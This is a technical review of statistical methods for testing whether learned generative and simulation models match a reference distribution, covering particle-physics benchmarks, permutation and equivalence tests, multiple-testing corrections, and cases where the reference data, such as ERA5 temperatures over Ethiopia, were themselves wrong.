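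Cappelli and colleagues converted each p-value to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a normal distribution has that probability. A Z-score of 3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, and 5 to about three in ten million. With 200 repeats, the smallest p-value they could measure directly was 1/201, or a Z-score of about 2.6. For larger discrepancies, they fitted a chi-squared curve to the null values and calculated p-values from its tail. The curve fitted well, but they do not yet know why. A Z-score of 10 is therefore good evidence of a large discrepancy, but not a precise measurement of it.

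### Gaussian mixtures and particle jets

Cappelli and colleagues first tested the method on distributions they knew exactly, which were mixtures of three Gaussian clusters in 4, 8, 20 or 30 dimensions. For each mixture, they trained three normalising flows, networks that turn random noise into samples through reversible steps, one each on 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 examples. They then ran NPLM with the true distribution as the reference, and again with the model as the reference. Each cell gives the two median Z-scores in that order.

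| Training examples | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9 / 7.3 | 8.9 / 6.8 | 14.5 / 10.2 | 15.0 / 9.8 |
| 200,000 | 4.8 / 3.0 | 9.9 / 6.3 | 6.5 / 4.1 | 7.3 / 4.9 |
| 500,000 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 1.8 |

The scores fell as the training set grew, as they should if NPLM measures model quality. In eight dimensions, the score rose slightly between 100,000 and 200,000 examples when the true distribution was the reference. This rise is within the spread of about one unit between repeated tests, and it could also reflect chance variation in training, because each combination had only one network.

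The discrepancy was larger in every case when the true distribution was the reference. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that the networks put some samples in regions where the true distribution has almost none. Such samples count heavily when the test sums f over the model's outputs, but summing f over true data mostly misses these regions because the data seldom fall there. KL divergence has the same asymmetry. Using the true distribution as the reference also lets the auditor reuse one null distribution for every model. Using the model as the reference requires a new null distribution each time, but it can help when true samples are scarce.

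NPLM also gives every sample its own score. Cappelli and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 1% of generated samples from two of the four-dimensional networks. The selected samples from the network trained on 100,000 examples lay mostly in the tails of the distribution, where the network had also learned the correlations badly. Those from the network trained on 500,000 examples were more evenly spread, and most of their high scores were due to chance.

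The second test used FlowSim, a learned simulator of particle jets that describes each jet by 16 quantities. Cappelli and colleagues compared it with the conventional simulation that it imitates, so this was not an external check. With a million reference jets, the median Z-score was 1.0 for 10,000 generated jets, 3.8 for 50,000 and 11.8 for 200,000. Reversing the roles of the two simulators gave 0.8, 3.5 and 11.2, differences smaller than the uncertainties. The score rose only because larger samples made the same fault in FlowSim easier to detect.

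### Six test statistics compared

Grossi and colleagues compared NPLM with five other statistics on the same data. Two were sliced distances, which project the samples onto many directions, compare them along each one and average the results. They distorted a known distribution by increasing amounts and recorded the smallest distortion each statistic could detect with a 5% false-alarm rate. These are the results for 20 correlated Gaussian variables and 20,000 samples in each set, where lower values mean a more sensitive test.

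| Statistic | Shifted means | Shuffled values | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPLM | 0.054 | 0.0027 | 4.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.072 | 0.0075 | 0.12 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| MMD | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| Sliced Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Averaged Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.070 | not detected | 0.011 |

The statistics performed similarly on shifted means but very differently on shuffled values. The Fréchet distance probably did well on the shuffled values because the data were Gaussian and shuffling changes their covariance, which this distance measures.

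Across all the experiments, NPLM was usually the best or second-best statistic. On three summary quantities for simulated particle jets, it was up to a hundred times as sensitive as some of the other statistics. Its advantage was smaller in problems with up to 100 dimensions, where kernel methods tend to become less effective. It was also far from the theoretical limit. When Grossi and colleagues used the exact formulas for both distributions, a likelihood-ratio test detected a shift in the means about five times smaller than NPLM could.

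NPLM also takes more work to set up. Cappelli and colleagues normally set the kernel width to the 90th percentile of the distances between reference points. Grossi and colleagues found that this rule works poorly for some data, because points in a mixture may be close together within a cluster and far apart between clusters. In those cases they chose a width from the smaller distances. Both groups tuned the test on reference data alone, which prevents an auditor from choosing settings that favour a particular verdict on the model. The settings still affect which faults the test detects best.

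For a final audit, better sensitivity is worth a few seconds per test, although estimating the null distribution may require hundreds or thousands of tests. A faster statistic is more practical during development, when researchers want to check many versions of a model. The averaged Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the fastest, but it requires a separate check of correlations.

### The calorimeter challenge

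Particle physicists compared many of these scores in the Fast Calorimeter Simulation Challenge, which began in 2022. A particle that enters a calorimeter produces a shower of secondary particles, and the learned models had to generate the energy left in each cell of the detector. The four datasets had between 368 and 40,500 cells per shower. *CaloChallenge 2022* reports 59 submissions from 31 models.

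The reference was a separate set of showers from Geant4, the physics simulator that also produced the training data. The challenge was therefore a large held-out test, but it is good evidence on whether different scores agree. The organisers compared histograms of physical quantities, such as the energy in each layer and the shower width, and used the same quantities to compute a Fréchet distance and a kernel distance (a version of the MMD). They also checked the correlations between layers and whether generated and reference showers were close neighbours.

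For each submission, they trained classifiers to distinguish its showers from Geant4's, using either the cell energies or the physical quantities. They also trained one classifier to tell all the submissions apart and used it to find which one the Geant4 showers most resembled. These are some of the results for photon showers, with both distances multiplied by 1,000.

| Source of showers | AUC, cell energies | AUC, physical quantities | Kernel distance | Fréchet distance |
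|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| CaloINN | 0.626 | 0.638 | 0.23 ± 0.22 | 3.90 ± 0.17 |
| CaloDiffusion | 0.635 | 0.536 | −0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.65 ± 0.13 |
| CaloScore | 0.751 | 0.552 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.13 |
| CaloVAE+INN | 0.889 | 0.966 | 1.21 ± 0.05 | 14.59 ± 0.17 |
| CaloMan | 1.000 | 0.999 | 11.11 ± 0.55 | 141.38 ± 0.47 |

The scores broadly agreed on which submissions were good and which were poor. Submissions with larger histogram differences usually had higher AUCs, and the separate classifiers gave results similar to those of the single classifier. But the scores often ranked the best submissions differently. CaloINN had the lowest AUC on cell energies, yet its Fréchet distance was about nine times CaloScore's. On showers from pions, another kind of particle, the DNNCaloSim model had the best AUC on cell energies and the best result from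 the single classifier, but three other submissions beat it on histograms, Fréchet distance and kernel distance.

The kernel distance could not distinguish CaloDiffusion or CaloScore from Geant4, although the classifiers could. Part of this disagreement comes from the inputs, since the cell energies contain details that the physical quantities leave out. But classifiers given only the physical quantities also detected a small difference, with AUCs of 0.536 and 0.552, compared with 0.499 for Geant4.

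For CaloVAE+INN, the classifier given the cell energies had an AUC of 0.889, while the one given the physical quantities had an AUC of 0.966. The physical quantities are calculated from the cell energies, so they contain no extra information about how the showers differ, and an ideal classifier given the cell energies should do at least as well. The first classifier therefore missed some of the differences.

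For the two larger datasets, the organisers added a stronger classifier that treats each shower as a three-dimensional image. On the largest dataset, it gave all but the best three submissions an AUC of 1. It detected faults better but could not usefully rank most of the models, so the organisers used the weaker classifiers for their overall comparison of quality and speed. An auditor faces the same choice, because the most sensitive test may be little help in judging which of two imperfect models is closer to the reference.

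*Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) criticises scores from this period for weak control of statistical uncertainty. Differences between models often depended on the bins, sample size or settings, and it was unclear whether they were larger than chance would produce. The criticism is only partly fair to the challenge. Its organisers trained each classifier ten times and measured how much histograms varied between pairs of Geant4 samples, but they did not use these measurements to set a common false-alarm rate for all the scores.

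### Current recommendations

Diefenbacher and colleagues wrote their 2026 review for VERaiPHY, a series on validation standards for machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. They recommend combining several checks, because no single check is best at finding every fault. Physical checks, including histograms and conservation laws, are the easiest to interpret. A global measure such as the MMD quickly compares all the variables, and a classifier helps locate the faults. For formal tests, they consider MMD-based scores easier to interpret statistically than Fréchet distances, because the MMD has an unbiased estimator and a known distribution for large samples.

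They also separate choosing a statistic from calibrating it, which means finding out what values it takes when the model and the reference agree. One general calibration method is a permutation test, in which the auditor pools the two sets of samples, shuffles the labels that record their source and recomputes the statistic. Suppose the auditor does this 999 times and only four of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original one. Counting the original as well, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The method works with any of the statistics above and does not assume Gaussian data, but the samples must be independent. With NPLM, the auditor would have to retrain the classifier after every shuffle.

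## Turning a distance into a verdict

To convert a distance between a model and a reference into a p-value, the auditor needs its null distribution, which is the distribution of values it takes when the two agree. Even a perfect model's samples never match the reference exactly, and the size of the mismatch depends on the measure, its settings and the number of samples. With 1,000 decay times in 100 bins, for example, a perfect model has an average KL divergence of about 0.05 nats, while the statistic of the New Physics Learning Machine can average about 98.

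### Permutations and simulated repetitions

An auditor who has only two sets of samples can get the null distribution from a permutation test. If the model and the reference agree, every shuffle of the labels that record each sample's source is equally likely. If b of m shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The samples must be independent, but successive structures in a molecular simulation are not. Shuffling spreads each run of similar structures over both groups. This makes the shuffled distances smaller than the distance between two separate simulations of the same molecule, so a good model can fail the test.

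When new reference samples are easy to generate, the auditor can simulate the whole audit instead. For the decay law, the auditor would generate 10,000 decay times with a mean of 100 seconds, compute their Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the law, and do this 999 times. The slow-clock model's distance of 0.039 would be larger than all 999 simulated values, so b is 0 and p is 0.001. Each repetition must include every choice that depends on the data, such as bin positions. Cappelli and colleagues also stress that the test samples must be independent of the model's training data, since reusing those data would make the distance too small.

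The "+1" counts the original distance as one more draw from the null distribution. If the model is perfect, the original distance is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values, like an observation among the members of a calibrated weather ensemble. The probability that b or fewer of the other values are at least as large is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes the same correction as adding the unshuffled data to the set of permutations.

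In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) found that many genetics programs left out the correction and reported b/m. With 20 repetitions and a 5% threshold, an auditor who did this would reject a model when b was 0 or 1. A perfect model has a 2 in 21 chance of this, so the false-alarm rate would be 9.5%. The error is worse when there are many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any real effect, and no later correction for the number of tests would remove them.

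### Sample size and power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a fault of a given size. Suppose an auditor checks only the mean of the decay times, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The average of n correct decay times has a standard deviation of 100/√n seconds. With 850 samples this is 3.4 seconds, so the auditor rejects any model whose average is more than 6.7 seconds from 100. The fast-clock model, with a mean of 110 seconds, fails about 80% of the time. Detecting the slow-clock model with the same power takes about 730 samples, because its decay times vary less.

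With 100 samples, the auditor would detect the fast-clock model's error less than one time in five. Passing that test is weak evidence of agreement, because a model with a 10% error would usually pass too. FlowSim, the learned simulator of particle jets, had a Z-score of only 1.0 with 10,000 generated jets, but its fault was clear with 200,000.

With a million samples, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.1 seconds. A model with a mean of 100.3 seconds would then fail about 85% of the time, although an error of 0.3% may not matter to its users. *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics* describes how such tests can validate a bad model when data are scarce and reject a useful one when data are plentiful.

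### Why large tests reject every fitted model

A model can fail a large test even if its form is correct and its training data contain no systematic error. Suppose a developer fits an exponential distribution to 10,000 decays with a true mean lifetime of 100 seconds. By chance, the fitted mean will typically be wrong by about 1 second. In a test with 10,000 new decays, the average is uncertain by about the same amount, so the error is hard to detect. With a million new decays, the uncertainty falls to 0.1 seconds, so a 1-second error is ten times the uncertainty and the model fails.

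Badaracco and colleagues used a normal distribution to show that a test's verdict depends on its sample size. They fitted the mean and standard deviation to 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples, then tested each fit against new samples from the true distribution. Tests with few new samples could not distinguish the fit from the true distribution, but tests rejected the fit once the new samples outnumbered the training samples.

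They also worked out how the effect depends on the number of parameters. For a model of the correct form with P fitted parameters, random variation in N training samples adds an average of about P/(2N) nats to the KL divergence of the truth from the fit, or 1/(2N) per parameter. Each test sample adds this much evidence against the fit on average, so the most powerful possible test begins to detect the error at roughly N/P samples. This calculation holds only when P is much smaller than N, so it does not apply directly to large neural networks.

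Real tests usually need more samples than this, because the most powerful test requires knowing the true distribution in advance. One of the models that Badaracco and colleagues studied had 383 parameters and 100,000 training samples, which puts the theoretical limit at about 260 test samples. Their standard test began to reject the model at around 10,000 test samples.

### Testing a family of models

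The remedy that Badaracco and colleagues propose is to replace the single fitted model with a family of models that the same training process could plausibly have produced. Their method, SIGMA, works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters.
2. Calculate how much the fitted parameters would vary between training samples.
3. Adjust the parameters to fit the test data as well as possible, with a penalty that grows as they move further from their original values, measured in units of their uncertainty.
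4. Fit the test data again, this time also allowing 500 local bumps or dips in the density.
5. Calculate the test statistic, t = 2[max ℓ(v, α) − max ℓ(v, 0)]. Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the test data minus the penalties, v is the set of parameter shifts and α is the set of bump sizes.

The statistic is large only if the bumps explain something that a reasonable shift in the parameters cannot. Badaracco and colleagues simulated its null distribution in two ways. In the Gaussian version, they shifted the model's parameters at random according to their estimated uncertainties and generated test data from the shifted model. In the bootstrap version, they generated a new training set from the fitted model, fitted a new mixture to it, and tested that mixture against data from the original fit. The bootstrap takes much more computing, but it also captures the variation that arises because the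 fitting algorithm can settle on different solutions.

The researchers first tried the method on a toy problem with two variables, one of which had two peaks and the other a long tail on one side. They then used simulated particle jets, which a neural network had reduced to four numbers each. In both cases, the training set had 100,000 samples, and the test data came from the same source as the training data. Correct p-values have a median of 0.5, so the researchers recorded how large the test set could get before the median fell below that. The jet results are for mixtures with at least 256 clusters.

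| Null hypothesis | Toy problem | Particle jets |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted model is exact | about 10,000 | below 10,000 |
| Family of models, Gaussian version | about 20,000 | about 10,000 |
| Family of models, bootstrap version | at least 200,000 | about 20,000 |

On the toy problem, the bootstrap version worked for every test set size Badaracco and colleagues tried, up to twice the size of the training set. For jets, the p-values fell noticeably with more than 20,000 samples, but much less than with the standard test. They estimated the overall improvement at about a factor of ten.

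The method does not account for error caused by a model of the wrong form. A jet mixture with only 128 clusters did visibly worse than the larger ones, probably because it was too simple to describe the data. More training data cannot remove this kind of error, and a large enough test will still detect it. Adding clusters reduces the error but also adds parameters that the data may not determine well.

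Neural networks are harder to handle because their parameters have no comparable uncertainty estimate. Badaracco and colleagues combined up to 128 separately trained normalising flows and treated each flow's weight as uncertain. On the toy problem, the largest combination still passed with 200,000 test samples. On jets, allowing for the uncertainty made no difference, because changing the weights could not correct errors that the flows had in common. The test rejected every combination by the time it had about 20,000 samples.

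SIGMA is also limited to a small number of variables, and its results depend on the width of the bumps. Reducing the width from 0.4 to 0.1 on the toy problem made the bootstrap version's p-values too high. The fitted mixtures contained narrow clusters that the real distribution lacked, so the simulated experiments showed larger discrepancies than the real data did.

In an external audit, allowing for the uncertainty of the fit would not usually hide a systematic error in the training data. A model fitted to 10,000 records from the slow clock has a mean of about 90 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.9. The true mean is 100 seconds, so the error is about eleven times the uncertainty and the model still fails. But a model fitted to only 100 accurate records could easily be wrong by 10 seconds and pass, because an error that large is normal with so few records. The method tests whether a model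 is as good as its training data allow, which may not be good enough for its users.

### Fixing a tolerance and testing for equivalence

An auditor can instead use an equivalence test, which sets the largest acceptable error and requires evidence that the model's error is smaller. Drug researchers use these tests to show that two drugs have similar effects, and Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, applied them to a model of forest growth. They objected that a conventional test assumes the model is acceptable, so a model is more likely to pass when the test has low power. An equivalence test assumes the model is unacceptable until the data show otherwise.

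Suppose the users of a decay model can accept a mean between 98 and 102 seconds. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to see whether the data rule out a mean of 98 or less and a mean of 102 or more. The model passes only if the data rule out both, which requires the average plus or minus 1.645 standard errors to lie entirely between 98 and 102.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, as *Multiple testing* (2026) points out in an example comparing potato varieties. If the model's mean is outside the range, it is either too low or too high. The model can then pass only if the test for that error misses it, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

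The table compares this procedure with a conventional test of whether the mean is exactly 100 seconds.

| Model's true mean | Samples | Chance of passing conventional test | Chance of passing equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 seconds | 100 | over 80% | 0% |
| 100.3 seconds | 1,000,000 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 100 seconds | 10,000 | 95% | 28% |
| 100 seconds | 40,000 | 95% | 98% |

The equivalence test gives the more useful answer in the first two rows, but even a perfect model needs about 21,000 samples for an 80% chance of passing. A model that fails with fewer samples may still be within the tolerance, so the auditor should distinguish a model that is outside the tolerance from an inconclusive result. With 10,000 samples, an average between about 99.6 and 100.3 seconds shows that the model is within the tolerance, and an average below 96.4 or above 103.7 shows that it is outside.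 Any other average is inconclusive, and the auditor needs more samples.

An auditor could also assume that the model is within the tolerance and reject the model only if the data show otherwise. Statisticians call this tolerant or robust testing. According to *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025), the smallest difference that such a test can detect is the same as for an equivalence test, up to a constant factor. The two tests differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. If a model's errors could do harm, it seems reasonable to put that burden on the developer.

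*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends equivalence testing from means to whole distributions. One of its tests estimates the MMD between the two sets of samples, adds an allowance for sampling noise in each set, calculated by resampling the data, and passes the model only if the total is below the tolerance. A simpler version based on a normal approximation passed unacceptable models too often when the tolerance was small. The simpler version had the same problem with images of handwritten digits, where the reference contained only ones and the test samples were a mixture of ones and threes.

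They also developed a test for references whose density is known only up to a constant, such as the Boltzmann distribution of a molecule. It uses the kernel Stein discrepancy, which needs the slope of the log density at each of the model's samples but no reference samples. For a molecule, that slope is the force on the atoms divided by kT. But the forces within one stable shape contain no information about how often the molecule takes another, so a model that generated only one of two well-separated shapes could pass this test, as it could a check based on effective sample size.

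### Who sets the tolerance

The right tolerance depends on what the model is for, so the same distance can justify different verdicts. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) gives examples from particle physics. If a network that selects interesting jets finds 60% of them instead of 80%, physicists need more data, but their conclusions remain valid as long as they account for the lower rate. If a learned simulator gets the tail of an energy distribution wrong and physicists use it to estimate a background, the error carries over into the result. They can still use the simulator if they correct it with independent data until the remaining error is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and include that error in the final uncertainty.

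One practical way to set a tolerance is to compare the model's error with the uncertainty of the planned measurement. If an experiment will measure a lifetime to within 2 seconds, a model error of 0.3 seconds would raise the combined uncertainty only to about 2.02 seconds, while an error of 10 seconds would account for most of it.

Liu and Gandy propose choosing the tolerance from the data instead, as the smallest value at which a good model would have, for example, an 80% chance of passing. This helps show what a given number of samples can establish. But the tolerance then depends on the number of samples, so a small audit would accept larger errors than a large one, whatever the consequences for users. Liu and Gandy note that in some fields, such as clinical trials, existing regulations may supply the tolerance.

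It is also hard to choose an acceptable divergence. For the decay law, a mean that is 2% too high gives a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats with the model first. A model that is otherwise correct but never produces an outcome whose reference probability is one in 5,000 has about the same divergence. The missing outcome might not matter to someone measuring lifetimes, but it might be the main concern for someone studying rare events. Tolerances are therefore easier to justify for specific observables, in their own units. If the auditor needs a single score for the whole distribution, they can distort the reference by a known amount and compute the resulting score.

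The people who use a model's output are usually the best judges of which errors matter. A developer has a reason to make the tolerance generous, so the users and the auditor should agree on the tolerance and the number of samples before the test.

### Many observables at once

Most audits check more than one observable, and each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. With m independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives this probability as over 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100.

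The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real faults harder to detect. It also requires more permutations. With 120 observables, the threshold is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), where m is now the number of permutations, so the auditor needs at least 2,399 permutations for each observable.

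The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of reported differences that are false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no greater than its threshold, and reports a difference for that observable and all those before it. Suppose five observables have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.6. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor reports the first three. The auditor would report only the first with the Bonferroni correction, and the first four with no correction.

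Climate modellers use this method to check whether a software change has altered a model's simulated climate. Kelleher and Mahajan (2026) studied E3SM, a conventional physics-based climate model, in *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction*. E3SM's developers run 30 simulations with the old code and 30 with the new, then compare the global averages of about 120 quantities, such as temperature and rainfall. An auditor of a learned model faces the same statistical problem, although the reference here is an earlier version of the same model rather than an external one.

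The existing rule was to fail the new code if more than 13 quantities differed at the 5% level. Its developers had derived that number from an earlier version of the model, and in routine use the false-alarm rate was about 7.5%. Kelleher and Mahajan recalculated the limit for the current version and lowered it to 11, which brought the false-alarm rate close to 5%. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which fails the code if even one difference is still significant after correction, the rate was about 3.3%. This method also doesn't need a large set of simulations to set a limit.

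Kelleher and Mahajan then changed some of the model's settings on purpose to measure the power of both rules, or how often they detect a real change. When a cloud setting was changed by 1%, both rules detected it only 3% to 4% of the time, no more often than they would raise a false alarm. When the same setting was changed by 5%, the old rule detected it over 80% of the time and the new one over 90%. If new code passes, the developers can therefore conclude that its effect is probably smaller than that of a 5% change in the cloud setting, but not that it has no effect.

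If a model must pass an equivalence test on every observable, the chance of wrongly accepting a bad model does not grow with the number of tests, because it would have to pass even the test on its worst observable. But a good model becomes more likely to fail. If it has a 98% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 67% chance of passing them all, so the auditor needs more samples per test to make up for this.

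These corrections cover only the tests the auditor planned. An auditor who searches the samples for a suspicious region and then tests it on the same samples has in effect run many unrecorded tests. The difference will look more significant than it is, because the auditor chose the region for its unusual values. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and Grosso and colleagues recommend testing such a finding on independent data or correcting for the implicit comparisons. When a classifier points to a possible fault in a learned model, the auditor can usually generate new samples from the model to retest the region, but also needs reference samples that were not used in the search.

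## What happens when the reference is wrong

A miscalibrated reference leads an auditor to fail a correct model and to pass a model that has the same error as the reference. Anyone who used the slow clock's records as a reference would make both mistakes, because every value in them is 10% too short. Random noise in a reference causes the same two mistakes, even though it leaves the average unchanged.

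### Noise in the reference

Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an instrument adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every reading. The variances of independent quantities add, so the readings have a variance of 1 + 0.4² = 1.16. An auditor who treats the readings as the truth compares every model with a distribution whose standard deviation is about 8% too large.

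For two normal distributions with the same mean, the KL divergence with the model first is ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the model's variance divided by the reference's. A perfect model has r = 1/1.16 and scores about 0.005 nats, slightly more than the fast-clock model scored against the decay law. A model that reproduces the instrument's noise has r = 1 and scores zero, although it produces values above 3 about twice as often as they really occur.

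With 1,000 samples, a test of the variance at the 5% level would reject the perfect model about 90% of the time, and more often with more samples. A model halfway to the noisy reference, with a variance of 1.08, scores 0.0012 nats. A developer who used the score to choose between versions would therefore move away from the perfect model.

Noise distorts the score more when variables are strongly correlated. If the temperatures at two weather stations have a correlation of 0.9 and both thermometers are this noisy, the correlation between their readings falls to 0.78. A perfect model then scores 0.17 nats, more than 30 times its score with one variable, and the auditor might conclude that the model exaggerates the correlation between the stations.

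### A temperature error over Ethiopia

ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), supplies both training and test data for many learned weather models. Google DeepMind trained one of them, GraphCast, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study GraphCast's mistakes. They ran a six-hour GraphCast forecast from ERA5 every six hours between 2014 and 2016, and compared the forecast temperatures two metres above the ground with those in ERA5.

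On some mornings, GraphCast appeared to be as much as 5 °C too cold over an area about 1,000 kilometres across, centred near Addis Ababa. Christensen and colleagues counted an event whenever GraphCast averaged more than 1.5 °C colder than the reference over a fixed part of the Ethiopian Highlands. Events occurred on 7.2% of days at 06:00 UTC (9 a.m. in Ethiopia), but on no more than 1.5% of days at the other three times they checked. In the four earlier years they sampled, the share at 06:00 ranged from 0.5% in 2000 to 8.0% in 1980.

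In a day-by-day plot of the morning temperatures, the sudden jumps appeared in ERA5 but not in GraphCast's forecasts. Short forecasts from ECMWF's conventional physics-based model didn't have the jumps either. ECMWF's operational analysis, its routine estimate of current conditions, had the same jumps as ERA5.

A brief weather event could still have warmed the highlands without either forecasting model predicting it, so Christensen and colleagues compared the event days with other days. They found no significant difference in cloud, rain, evaporation or humidity. The temperatures of the ground surface and the air higher up did not jump either, and real warming of several degrees at two metres would very probably have affected them too.

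Co-authors at ECMWF traced the error to the way the centre's software uses weather stations. To estimate the two-metre temperature at 06:00, the software starts with a short forecast for that time. It adjusts nearby station readings for altitude, subtracts the forecast from them, and corrects the forecast by a weighted sum of the differences, leaving out any reading more than 7.5 degrees from the forecast. If a station has no reading for 06:00, the software uses the station's closest reading within three hours, or the later one if two are equally close.

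A cluster of Ethiopian stations often sends no report at 06:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. local time, but does send one at 09:00 UTC, which is noon. The software then compares a noon temperature with a forecast for 9 a.m. If the forecast is 16 degrees and the noon reading is 25, the software rejects the reading because the 9-degree difference is too large. On a day that warms up less, the noon reading might be 23, and the software accepts it. Only 20 to 30 readings cover a region about 700 kilometres square, so a few late ones can make the map too warm over a wide area. A reading from 03:00 UTC is often available too, but the software chooses the later one, so the error is always on the warm side.

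### An uncertainty estimate that was too small

ERA5 includes an uncertainty estimate, which comes from the spread among ten lower-resolution versions of the reanalysis. Christensen and colleagues compared this spread with the difference between ERA5 and GraphCast at Addis Ababa. They used GraphCast as a stand-in for the true temperature, because on event days the error in ERA5 accounts for most of the difference. Days with a larger spread tended to have larger errors, but the spread was only about half the size of the errors.

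On the 10% of days with the largest errors, the typical error was 3.0 K and the spread was 0.51 K, compared with a spread of about 0.45 K on other days. An auditor who trusted the stated uncertainty would have seen a discrepancy of about six standard deviations and concluded that GraphCast was wrong. The ten versions mainly represent random errors, but substituting noon readings for morning ones is a systematic error.

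Christensen and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators give less weight to data with a large spread. This would have helped little on the worst days in Ethiopia, when the spread was barely larger than usual. Their proposals for the software address the cause more directly. The software would compare each reading with a forecast for the same time, and would use earlier and later readings equally.

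### The effect on GraphCast

GraphCast was trained on data containing these errors. On days without an event, its 06:00 forecasts for the region were 0.14 K too warm on average. Only about 1% of land areas of the same size had a larger warm bias, although cold biases of that size were fairly common. When GraphCast started from a map containing the error, typically about 3 K, its 12:00 forecasts were only about 0.1 K colder than usual.

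Christensen and colleagues conclude that the error had little effect on GraphCast, and suggest that the model may have learned to detect when the two-metre temperature is inconsistent with the rest of the atmosphere. The small warm bias may have a simpler explanation. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the mean, and if 7% of mornings are unpredictably 3 K too warm, the mean rises by about 0.2 K. The small effect on the 12:00 forecasts is better evidence for their suggestion, because a model that relied heavily on the two-metre temperature would have carried more of the error into those forecasts.

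A standard evaluation against ERA5 would penalize GraphCast for roughly correct forecasts on event days. A model that had learned to reproduce the jumps would score better.

### Satellites that disagreed with climate models

A much longer dispute concerned conventional climate models, which researchers build from physical equations. These models predict that greenhouse gases warm both the surface and the troposphere, the lowest 8 to 12 kilometres of the atmosphere, with the strongest warming high above the tropics. In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published the first analysis of satellite temperature trends and found no obvious trend between 1979 and 1988. This result cast doubt on both the models and the surface thermometers, as Thorne, Lanzante and colleagues (2011) describe in *Tropospheric temperature trends*.

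The satellites measure microwaves from oxygen molecules, which indicate the average temperature of a thick layer of air. No satellite lasts for decades, so researchers join the records of many satellites and correct for changes in their orbits. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found that the satellites had been losing height, which produced an artificial cooling in the Huntsville record.

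The local time at which the satellites crossed the equator also drifted. A satellite that first passes over at 2 p.m. and years later at 5 p.m., for example, can record cooling even when the climate has not changed. The Huntsville team had corrected for this drift, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that the correction had the wrong sign, according to the Swiss Academy of Sciences summary *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate reported that the team acknowledged the mistake and corrected its data. The mistake mattered most in the tropics and for one satellite, NOAA-11. After the correction, four groups' records showed the troposphere warming by 0.12, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.24 degrees per decade.

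Weather balloons had seemed to confirm the early satellite record. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported trends from 1979 of −0.06 degrees per decade for satellites and −0.07 for balloons. Both trends became positive once researchers removed the effects of volcanic eruptions and El Niño. But the balloons' instruments had also changed over the years, and later research found that many balloon records also contained false cooling. The two records agreed partly because both had errors in the same direction.

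Another group later claimed that models and observations of the tropics differed by a statistically significant amount. Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008) replied that this claim relied on older data and a flawed test. They found no fundamental discrepancy after including the uncertainty in the observations and in the trends estimated from them. Thorne and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their review, and attributed the controversy mainly to poor knowledge of these uncertainties. However, the larger uncertainties also made the comparison a weaker test of the models, because a wider range of predictions would fit the data.

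### What remained in dispute

The main remaining disagreement was over the tropics. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2021), in *Using Climate Model Simulations to Constrain Observations*, tried to find out which side was wrong by comparing temperature with water vapour, which other satellite instruments measure. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so the two trends should be linked. In 289 simulations, water vapour over the tropical oceans increased by about 5.4% for each degree of warming in the middle and upper troposphere.

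Satellites measured an increase in water vapour of 1.46% per decade from 1988 to 2019. At the simulated rate of increase per degree, this corresponds to a warming of about 0.27 degrees per decade, roughly twice the warming in the Huntsville record. Even with the satellite temperature record closest to the models, water vapour increased more per degree of warming than in all but three of the simulations.

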